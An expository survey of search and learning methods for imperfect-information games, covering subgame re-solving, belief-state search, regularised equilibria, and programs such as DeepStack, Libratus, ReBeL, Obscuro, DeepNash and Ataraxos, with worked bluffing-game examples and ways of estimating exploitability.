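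Brown and Sandholm's own "reach" method takes into account what the opponent gave up through earlier mistakes. Player 1 could sell a heads coin for $0.50, so playing on with heads for less is a mistake. Player 2 can therefore let the value of playing on with heads rise to $0.50 without giving player 1 a reason to do it, and so can defend better against tails. If the same mistake leads to several subgames, they have to share this slack, because a program that solves each one separately could otherwise use the same slack more than once.

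The limits in the last row can't be known exactly without solving the game, but a program can estimate them. In a version of hold'em that ends after the second betting round, a simplified game 0.02% of the full size gave player 1 a strategy that lost 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a best response. Yet the same simplified game estimated player 2's equilibrium winnings at 35 thousandths, close to the true 37. If the estimates are off by at most Δ, Maxmargin's exploitability is within 2Δ of the lowest that can be reached by changing only the subgames. The result may still be more exploitable than the blueprint, which can't happen with plain re-solving.

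Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, in a large version of the same game. They used blueprints that sorted the second-round hands into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups.

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| No limits | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
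| Reach-Maxmargin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Estimated limits | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
| Estimated limits with reach and uncertainty | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Solving without limits did well with the two coarser blueprints but made the finest one almost ten times more exploitable. The method in the bottom row adds the slack from earlier mistakes. It also treats each limit as a random number around its estimate, so that the solver doesn't reject a strategy for slightly breaking one limit when it greatly lowers the value of another hand. Reach-Maxmargin gained little over Maxmargin, partly because the slack is split among the 1,755 different sets of shared cards possible after the first round.

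### Beliefs as positions

Another approach removes the hidden information by treating the public belief state as the position. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain the idea with a referee. Each of two players receives one of 52 cards, but only the referee sees them. On each turn, a player announces the probabilities of folding, calling and raising with each possible card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the real card. Both players then update the odds on both cards. Neither player knows anything the other doesn't, so this is a game of perfect information. It is also strategically the same as the original card game, assuming the players know each other's strategies.

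A position in the referee's game is the public history plus 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold, and a move is 156 probabilities. Positions in three-card poker are much smaller. After the first player checks, the position is the word "check" and one probability distribution over the three cards for each player, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026).

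In the bluffing game, the belief state after a bet is the chance β that player 1 holds the jack. If player 2 folds, player 1 gets 1. If she calls, player 1 gets −2β + 2(1 − β) = 2 − 4β. The subgame is therefore worth the smaller of 1 and 2 − 4β, so each belief state has a single value, as a chess position does. Backward induction works again, but over a continuous space of positions and moves. A program can't try every move, but it can improve a strategy in small steps, because the value is concave in player 1's beliefs and convex in player 2's.

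The value of each card, by contrast, jumps at β = 1/4. If β is below 1/4, player 2 folds and both cards are worth 1. If β is above 1/4, she calls, and the jack is worth −2 and the king 2. At exactly 1/4, the card values can be either pair or any mixture of the two, including the equilibrium values of −1 for the jack and 5/3 for the king. Player 1's equilibrium bluffing rate makes β exactly 1/4, so the non-correspondence problem remains. Many replies by player 2 achieve the belief state's single value, but most of them are exploitable.

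The paper's program, ReBeL, avoids this problem without limits on the opponent's hands. It runs CFR on the next few moves, picks one round of the run at random, and assumes that everyone plays the strategies from that round. In the bluffing game, suppose player 1 uses regret matching and player 2 plays a best response to each round's bluffing rate. Player 1's bluffing rates in the first 12 rounds are 0.5, 0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.3, 0.65, 0.5, 0.36, 0.20, 0.5, 0.39 and 0.27. Eight of them are above 1/3, so player 2 calls in those rounds and folds in the other four. If she picks one of the 12 rounds at random when the real bet comes and plays her strategy from that round, she calls with probability 2/3.

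Each reply is a pure strategy that player 1 could exploit if player 1 knew which round player 2 had drawn. Even if player 1 knows the whole procedure, the result of the draw stays hidden, so player 1 is in effect playing against the average reply. By the regret argument from the previous section, this average approaches an equilibrium strategy.

ReBeL learns the values of belief states by playing against itself. It solves a few moves ahead, adds the values of the hands at the starting position to its training data, moves to a belief state from a random round of the search, and repeats until the game ends. In a poker endgame small enough to measure exploitability exactly, the trained program was about as exploitable as the strategy from 125 passes of CFR over the whole game. Among small versions of Liar's Dice, its exploitability in the three largest was between 0.015 and 0.024, compared with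 0.001 or 0.002 for 1,024 passes of CFR over the whole game.

Sokota and colleagues list the method's drawbacks. The program has to follow the drawn strategy to the end of the part it searched, can't search again on the way, and must use as many passes during play as in training. Its reply can also change abruptly when the beliefs change slightly, as player 2's does at β = 1/4.

Researchers studying partially observable stochastic games, a general model of such problems, search the space of belief states while keeping upper and lower bounds on the value. In the bluffing game, each fixed reply by player 2 gives an upper bound, which is 1 for folding and 2 − 4β for calling. According to Sokota and colleagues, Delage and colleagues showed in 2022 how to extract an approximate equilibrium of the original game from such a search, with the payoffs unchanged. In our example, player 2 needs only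 the two replies behind the bounds. If she folds a third of the time and calls otherwise, she holds player 1 to 1/3 whatever the bluffing rate.

### Making the best reply unique

Sokota and colleagues remove the ties by changing the payoffs. Whenever a player acts, that player gains α times the entropy of the choice, and the opponent loses the same amount. Entropy measures randomness, and is 0 when one action is certain and about 0.69 for a fair coin toss between two actions. The game stays zero-sum, and every subgame now has exactly one equilibrium, which we call a regularised equilibrium.

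In the bluffing game, player 2's only best reply to a belief of β is now to call with probability

c = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − 4β)/α)).

At β = 1/4, this is 1/2. The reply changes smoothly with β, so player 1 can adjust it by bluffing more or less. If α = 0.1, player 1's best announcement is to bluff with 36.4% of jacks, and the only best reply is to call 66.4% of the time. These rates are also the equilibrium when nobody announces anything, so the backward calculation now gives the correct strategy for both players.

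This holds in every two-player zero-sum game. The first announced strategy must belong to an equilibrium, as before. Because each subgame has only one equilibrium, the later player's best reply must be the corresponding part of the whole game's equilibrium.

The answer solves the altered game exactly but only approximates a solution to the original. Sokota and colleagues prove that its exploitability in the original game is at most α × T × |ln ε|, where T is the number of moves and ε is the smallest probability that the reference strategy gives any action. If the reward is for plain randomness, the reference strategy chooses all actions equally often, so ε is 1/2 with two actions. In our example, the bound is 0.1 × 2 × 0.69, or about 0.14 chips. The actual exploitabilities are about 0.015 for player 1 and 0.003 for player 2.

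In the earlier rock-paper-scissors experiment, the strategies stayed highly exploitable in the original game when there was no reward. With a fixed reward, their exploitability settled at a low but positive level. When the reward shrank as the solver ran, their exploitability went to zero.

A small α might make the solver slow in practice. Sokota and colleagues point out that gradually shrinking the rewards had already matched CFR in small games, and that programs with large rewards had done well in large ones. In 2026, a program that searches belief states with regularised payoffs did significantly better against the poker program Slumbot than ReBeL or *Student of Games*, with a tenth of the training samples and 1/32 of the search budget. It can start a search at any point in the game, and its strategies are explicit instead of depending on a random draw. However, a win rate against one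 fixed opponent doesn't measure exploitability.

### Stopping before the end of the game

Re-solving to the end of a long game is still too much work, so a program has to stop partway and assign values to the positions there. One value per position isn't enough, so one solution is to assign values to belief states instead and update those values whenever the strategies in the search change.

Brown and colleagues proposed another approach in their 2018 work on depth-limited solving. When the search stops, the opponent chooses one of several complete strategies for the rest of the game, and that choice determines the payoffs. The opponent must make the same choice at all positions they can't tell apart.

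Suppose we stop the search in the bluffing game just after player 1 bets, and let player 2 choose between always folding and always calling without seeing player 1's card. If she folds, player 1 earns 1 with either card. If she calls, player 1 earns 2 with the king and loses 2 with the jack. Player 2 can now exploit player 1 for bluffing too often or too rarely, and the search returns a bluffing rate of 1/3.

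Brown and colleagues prove that this method always recovers an equilibrium strategy if the opponent can choose among all pure strategies and player 1 played an equilibrium strategy before the search began. A search that begins in the middle of the game also needs limits on the opponent's values. In practice a few options are enough, because the opponent chooses separately at each information set where the search stops, so ten options at each of 100 information sets give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

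Their poker program Modicum found the opponent's options in two ways. For the second betting round, it made three variants of the blueprint by making folding, calling or raising more likely. For the first, it repeatedly solved the truncated game, computed a good reply to the solution and added that reply to the options, until there were ten. Modicum beat Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot. Its blueprint took 700 processor-core hours to compute, compared with about two million for Baby Tartanian8 and 250,000 for Slumbot, and it played on a four-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The method needs a blueprint that is already close to an equilibrium, whereas ReBeL can learn values without one.

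### DeepStack and Libratus

The older approach to no-limit hold'em was to solve a simplified game in advance and look up the answers during play. Claudico, a program that used this approach, lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 0.091 big blinds per hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) cites tests of four such programs from the annual computer competition. Against the right opponent, each could lose more than 3 big blinds per hand, about four times what a player would lose by folding every hand.

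DeepStack keeps no strategy for the whole game. It re-solves the game every time it has to act, and between decisions it remembers only the probability of each hand it might hold, which researchers call its range, and a limit for each hand the opponent might hold. It updates them by three rules:

- After its own action, it takes new limits from the solution it has just computed and updates its range by Bayes' rule.
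- After a new shared card, it takes the limits that the last solution gave for that card and removes hands that have become impossible.
- After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

The last rule works because the old limits are what each hand was worth to the opponent before the opponent acted, and no action should let a hand earn more than that. In the bluffing game, the jack is worth −1 and the king 5/3 before player 1 decides whether to bet, and these values stay the limits after a bet. DeepStack can therefore answer a bet of any size without rounding it to one it has prepared for.

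Looking ahead at most four actions cuts the problem from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to no more than 10¹⁷. Beyond that depth, a neural network estimates the value of every hand from the pot, the shared cards and both players' ranges. The team trained one network on 10 million random situations with four shared cards and another on a million with three. They proved that if the network's error is below ε and the solver makes T passes, exploitability is below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. To act in under five seconds on one graphics card, the program considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting all its chips. This leaves about 10⁷ decision points, but the proof doesn't cover play with this restricted set of actions.

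In a study of 44,000 hands, DeepStack beat professional players (33 of them, according to Burch) by a statistically significant margin. Brown and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that these professionals didn't specialise in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown that DeepStack could beat the best earlier programs.

In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four of the best poker specialists. The players split $200,000 according to how well each did against the program, which gave them a reason to play hard. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a statistical significance of 99.98%. It used a precomputed blueprint for the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it solved the rest of the hand with limits, and solved it again after every bet by the opponent.

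That repeated solving probably mattered a lot. In a smaller game, Brown and Sandholm let one player make a bet that the other hadn't prepared for. When the other player rounded the bet to a familiar size, the reply was exploitable by 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Solving a new subgame instead reduced this to between 119 and 150, depending on the method.

ReBeL later played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had the best result of the four specialists who played Libratus. ReBeL won by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard deviation of 69, and never took more than five seconds to make a decision.

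These match results are weaker evidence for the safety guarantees than they may seem. According to the ReBeL paper, every earlier program that searched during play, including DeepStack and Libratus, solved at least some subgames without the limits that guarantee safety, because those limits tended to weaken play. The matches show that the programs beat strong people who had limited time to find the programs' weaknesses. Nobody can compute an exact best response in the full game to measure how much the programs could lose.

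### One number for every hidden hand

All these methods need more computation as the number of hidden situations grows. Re-solving needs a limit for each hand the opponent might hold and a probability for each hand the program might hold, and a belief state needs a probability for every hand on both sides. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) trains a network to supply the opponent's values, so that a search can start without solving the earlier parts of the game, but the program still has to list every position that fits the public information.

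The bluffing game has two possible hidden hands, and some popular games don't have many more hidden possibilities. In the official form of competitive Pokémon that *PokaiTrainer* (2026) covers, each player secretly picks four of six creatures. There are 15 ways to choose them, and at most six remain once the first two creatures appear.

In hold'em, a player can have any of 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 hands, so a belief state before the shared cards appear contains 2,652 probabilities, in one list for each player. The two players' hands can combine in about 1.6 million ways, but a program can work out the probability of each combination from the two lists and the deck. Each time the strategy changes, the program has to update the lists at every point where the search stops. Brown and colleagues estimate that the best specialised methods do this about 500 times per search. Modicum's network took in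 34 numbers and returned four, and each position needed only one evaluation. Learning Modicum's values took less than 1,000 core hours, compared with more than a million for DeepStack's.

The input to ReBeL's networks grows in proportion to the number of hidden hands. In Omaha, a form of poker, each player gets four private cards and can hold any of 270,725 hands, so a belief state for two players at the start of play would contain more than 540,000 probabilities.

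## Games with too many hidden possibilities to list

In Stratego, a two-player board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of the board and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. Some pieces are identical, such as the eight scouts and the six bombs, so there are about 1.4 × 10³³ different arrangements. A public belief state, which gives a probability for every hidden situation, would start with that many numbers for each player. A computer that handled 10¹⁸ numbers a second would take about 45 million years to go through one player's list. Re-solving is no easier, because it needs a limit for each arrangement the opponent might have chosen.

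Some programs search only a small sample of the possible positions. Others train a neural network to choose a move directly from what the player can see, and may then adjust that choice during play.

### Searching a sample of positions

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. A player wins by capturing the opponent's king, and nobody announces a check. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that plays the game.

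Obscuro can list the positions it might be in, which averaged about 17,000 in a test of 1,000 games. But the subgame must also contain every position that either player could confuse with one already in it. In Kuhn poker, following that chain from one deal brought in all six deals. In Fog of War chess, it can bring in more than 10¹⁸ positions. Zhang and Sandholm get this figure by supposing that all the pawns have locked together in the middle of the board and that each side's other pieces may stand anywhere on the three rows behind them. Each side then has about 2 × 10⁹ possible arrangements, so the two sides together have about 4 × 10¹⁸.

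Obscuro follows the chain for only one step. It starts with the positions in its previous move's search tree that fit its own observations, and if there are fewer than 256, it adds random ones that fit. It also keeps any positions in the old tree that the opponent could confuse with these, and drops everything else.

Suppose a program did this in Kuhn poker as player 1 with a jack. It would keep the deals J/Q and J/K, which fit what it can see. It would also keep K/Q and Q/K, which player 2 could confuse with J/Q and J/K respectively. It would drop Q/J and K/J, because player 2 can't be holding the jack. But the dropped deals can still matter. Passing with a king is worthwhile partly because player 2 sometimes bluffs with a jack, and the smaller subgame leaves out that bluff. A wrong strategy for the king then affects how player 2 should respond to a bet when holding a queen, and so how often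 player 1 should bluff with the jack.

To solve the subgame, Obscuro runs a fast version of CFR while it extends the tree, typically to about 11 moves deep and a million positions. It scores new positions with Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, which assumes both players can see the whole board. Each position again gets a single score, and in the bluffing game such scores could not determine the bluffing rate. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that a later program could let the opponent choose among several ways to continue the game, as Modicum did.

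Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the strongest earlier program and won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying skill. It then played 20 games over two days against the top-ranked human, who could study the first ten overnight, and won 16 to 4. It ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor.

Good play in this game must be partly random, because an opponent who could predict every move would in effect be playing ordinary chess. Yet Obscuro chooses among at most three moves, and plays only the most likely one if its solution breaks the limits on the opponent's values. Obscuro with this restriction scored 70.2% against a copy without it. Neither copy searched for patterns in the other's play, so we can't tell from this test whether the restriction makes Obscuro easier to exploit.

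Plain re-solving guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one. Obscuro lacks this guarantee because it drops positions that may matter and has no complete old strategy to compare with, only the unfinished search from its last move. Zhang and Sandholm prove that their way of growing the tree approaches an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game if it starts from the beginning of the game, has unlimited time and averages its strategies. In real play, Obscuro searches from a sample of positions for a few seconds and uses its latest strategy rather than their average. Within the trees it searched, the players could typically gain about half a pawn by switching strategy, but this measurement leaves out the rest of the game.

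Obscuro still has to list every position that fits its own observations, so it couldn't play Stratego.

### Learning without a list

A policy network is a neural network that takes in what one player can see and returns a probability for each move. A policy-gradient method trains it by having it play against itself and raising the probability of moves that led to better results than expected. Each game has one actual arrangement of hidden pieces, so training never has to list the others.

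Plain self-play can cycle, as best responses do in the bluffing game. DeepNash, a Stratego program from DeepMind, avoids this by learning in a regularised game. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a reference strategy for each player and change the payoffs. A player who makes a move with probability p, when the reference gives it probability r, pays the opponent η × ln(p/r). Moves that the player makes more often than the reference therefore cost something, and rarer ones bring in a payment.
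2. Let both players learn in this altered game until their strategies settle. The payments remove the cycles, and there is only one point where the strategies can settle.
3. Use that point as the new reference and repeat.

We can apply this to the payoff table of the bluffing game, with η = 0.1 and a coin toss as each player's first reference.

| Round | Bluffing rate | Calling rate |
|---|---|---|
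| First reference | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 38.9% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 32.9% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 32.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 66.5% |

The strength of the regularisation stays constant, but the strategies still approach the equilibrium of the original game because the payments vanish when a player's strategy matches the reference. Convergence can be proved for payoff tables, but DeepNash replaces the exact calculation with a neural network that learns from sampled games, so the proof doesn't cover it directly.

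DeepNash learned both to arrange its pieces and to move them, and it can produce billions of different arrangements. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked matches on Gravon, a website for online games, won 42, and reached third place in the site's Stratego rankings. Perolat and colleagues describe its strategy as an approximate equilibrium, but they couldn't measure how close the approximation was because computing a best response in Stratego is intractable.

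The Gravon result is also weaker than it looks. According to *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information*, most strong players had left the site by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents didn't know that they were playing a program, or that its strategy was fixed and they could safely repeat any trick that worked. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

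### One more learning step

Ataraxos, the program that beat the top players of Barrage Stratego, also plays the full game. Its training keeps the size of each update in proportion to the strength of the regularisation. Both start large, so the program improves quickly at first, and shrink as training goes on. Its developers found that shrinking the regularisation too fast gave quick gains at first, but then the network lost most of its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

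Ataraxos has one network for arranging the pieces, another for moving them, and a third, the belief network, for predicting the types of the opponent's hidden pieces. The belief network predicts one square at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so the result is a complete, plausible arrangement. The program can sample as many arrangements as it needs without listing every possible one.

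When it has to move, Ataraxos draws a set of arrangements and tries each candidate move on them. Its move network plays both sides for 40 moves, and the program averages the network's scores for the positions it reaches. Choosing the move with the best average would repeat the mistake of chess-style planning, because the averages assume that the opponent's strategy won't change. Ataraxos instead uses the averages for one more learning step, called magnetic mirror descent, which picks the new probabilities that maximise

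average value − α × (distance from the reference) − (1/η) × (distance from the current strategy).

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant α sets the regularisation strength, and η now sets the step size.

Suppose player 1's network in the bluffing game bluffs with 30% of jacks, and player 2 calls 64% of bets in its simulations. A bluff then earns 1 − 3 × 0.64 = −0.92 on average, while checking earns −1. Choosing the better move would mean bluffing with every jack, which has an exploitability of 1/3. If α = 0 and 1/η = 0.5, the learning step instead multiplies the odds of bluffing by e^(0.08/0.5), or about 1.17. This raises the bluffing rate to 33.5%, close to the equilibrium rate of 1/3.

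Staying close to the current strategy was essential in Stratego. The developers compared versions of Ataraxos on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. The move network alone rated 2095, and the full search raised this to 2218. Without the term that keeps the search close to the current strategy, the rating fell to 1733, because the search exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

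*The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning (2023)* introduced the idea behind this search. The program updates its strategy for the current decision as one more step of a learning algorithm would, instead of solving a subgame. If the algorithm tends to improve the strategy, the search should too, and it doesn't need a public belief state. In small versions of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players can't see each other's pieces, searches of this kind reduced estimated exploitability. However, one step can improve the strategy only so much, and more time makes the averages more accurate without adding steps.

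Training Ataraxos took 16 graphics processors for a week, and training its belief network took four more for four days. This would have cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. The developers estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million, and it used about 30 times as many games.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. The games took three weeks, which gave him time to prepare between them. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

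### Learning for longer during play

Kubicek and colleagues let the program continue learning at each decision instead of stopping after one step. They start from re-solving, in which the opponent can either take a stored value or enter the subgame. The program plays sampled games from the current position instead of writing out the whole re-solving game, and trains a copy of its policy network on them. Meanwhile, a small temporary network learns how often the opponent should enter in each hidden situation. A belief network supplies the starting positions, leaving out the effect of the opponent's earlier choices, as re-solving requires.

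They also asked what happens without the stored values, if the program learns against a fixed reference strategy. Suppose the reference has exploitability ε, no payoff is larger than R, and η is the strength of the regularisation. When the program solves the whole game this way, the exploitability of its new strategy is at most

ε + R × √(4ε/η).

This bound is loose. With ε = 0.01 and R = η = 1, it allows an exploitability of 0.21. If the program solves only a subgame, the bound applies only inside that subgame, and the strategy's exploitability in the whole game can be higher.

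Kubicek and colleagues first tested the methods in three small games where they could compute exploitability exactly. All the methods improved weak starting strategies, but re-solving made the strongest starting strategies in Leduc hold'em and Goofspiel slightly more exploitable. They attributed this to noise in the sampled games and too little learning time. In larger games, they played each method against a separately trained starting strategy that got the same extra time to continue its ordinary training. All the longer methods outperformed the single learning step, and in Battleship extra learning during play won more than 80% of games. The version without stored values often did better than the version with them, even though it is less safe in theory. Earlier poker programs that searched during play had shown the same pattern.

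### How well plain self-play does

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that plays without search. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, seeing only their own territory and the squares next to it. The program learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, with a small reward for randomness. It trained for seven days on four graphics processors, always against its current self.

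Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training rounds. In 500-game matches, this averaged network was stronger than the latest network at every checkpoint from round 4,000 onwards, by a mean of 65 Elo points. CFR averages strategies rather than parameters, but averaging parameters may help for a similar reason. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged network still handles opponents that the latest network has stopped meeting.

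The program came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the game's public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18. These results don't show how much a best response would win against the program.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) measured that directly in smaller games in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. Many researchers had believed plain policy-gradient methods don't work with hidden information, and used them mainly as weak baselines. Rudolph and colleagues suspected the baselines had poor settings, particularly too little reward for randomness.

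They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability for five games: a version of Liar's Dice, and two versions each of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. The games have between 6 million and 27 million information sets, yet each computation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. They then trained seven methods in a total of 7,000 runs, using over 345,000 hours of processor time:

- Three were plain policy-gradient methods, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent.
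- Three adapted older equilibrium-finding methods to neural networks. One trains against the average of its past strategies, one builds up a collection of best responses, and one uses a form of CFR.
- One was the method behind DeepNash.

The plain policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about as well as one another. DeepNash's method and the one that trains against past averages matched them in a few cases but usually did worse.

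This evidence covers only one set of conditions. Four of the five games are similar, only one method represented each older approach, and every run stopped after 10 million steps, although preliminary tests suggested that all the methods would have kept improving. Rudolph and colleagues expected the plain methods to win and also tuned the competing methods themselves, so they published all the settings and results for others to check.

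Theory is catching up with these experiments. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play reaches a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum game trees with hidden information. The proof covers the best strategy that appears during training, which need not be the last one.

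### Estimating exploitability in large games

Computing an exact best response requires a pass over the whole game tree, which is impossible in Stratego. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) freeze the strategy being tested and train an attacker against it, using search and reinforcement learning. The attacker's average winnings estimate the strategy's exploitability. If the two sides switch seats after every game, the value of the game cancels out, so the testers don't need to know it.

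Poker researchers had already used a simpler attacker, called local best response, to find the large weaknesses in the four poker programs that looked up precomputed answers. Local best response keeps track of the hands its opponent could hold and chooses the bet that would do best if nobody bet again.

Apart from the luck of the games played, such estimates can only be too low, because no attacker can win more on average than a best response does. A low estimate may therefore mean either that the strategy is good or that the attacker is poor. Suppose player 2 folds to every bet in the bluffing game, a strategy with an exploitability of 2/3. An attacker who has learned to bluff with half of the jacks averages 1/2 a chip, which is 1/6 more than the value of the game, so the estimate is 1/6. An attacker who has learned to bluff with every jack finds the full 2/3. An attacker who never bluffs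 averages 0 and finds no weakness.

In small games, Timbers and colleagues found that their estimates converged to the true exploitability. In large games the true value isn't known, but the attackers still found weaknesses, and one learned to exploit a version of AlphaZero.

We can think of Niemeijer as an attacker too. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, he averaged −0.7 a game against Ataraxos, so the match gives no evidence that Ataraxos is exploitable. It also gives no upper limit on how much a better attacker could win, and 20 games is very few compared with the millions that a trained attacker can play.

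Human attackers are still useful because they can notice a pattern after a few games, reason about how to use it, and may try plans that a learning program wouldn't find. They do best when they know that the strategy is fixed and have a reason to look for its flaws, as Niemeijer did and DeepNash's opponents on Gravon did not. In Barrage Stratego, Niemeijer first played 50 games against Ataraxos's network without search and lost by 26 wins to 21, with three draws. He then played 50 more against the full program, which arranged its pieces in the same way, and lost by 31 to 14, with five draws. The search therefore more than made up for whatever he had learned in the first series, but we can't tell how much he had learned.

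Nobody can now test DeepNash in this way, because DeepMind told Ataraxos's developers that DeepNash's code no longer works. The code for Ataraxos's Stratego experiments is public, so anyone with about $8,000 for computing could train a copy, freeze it and train an attacker against it.
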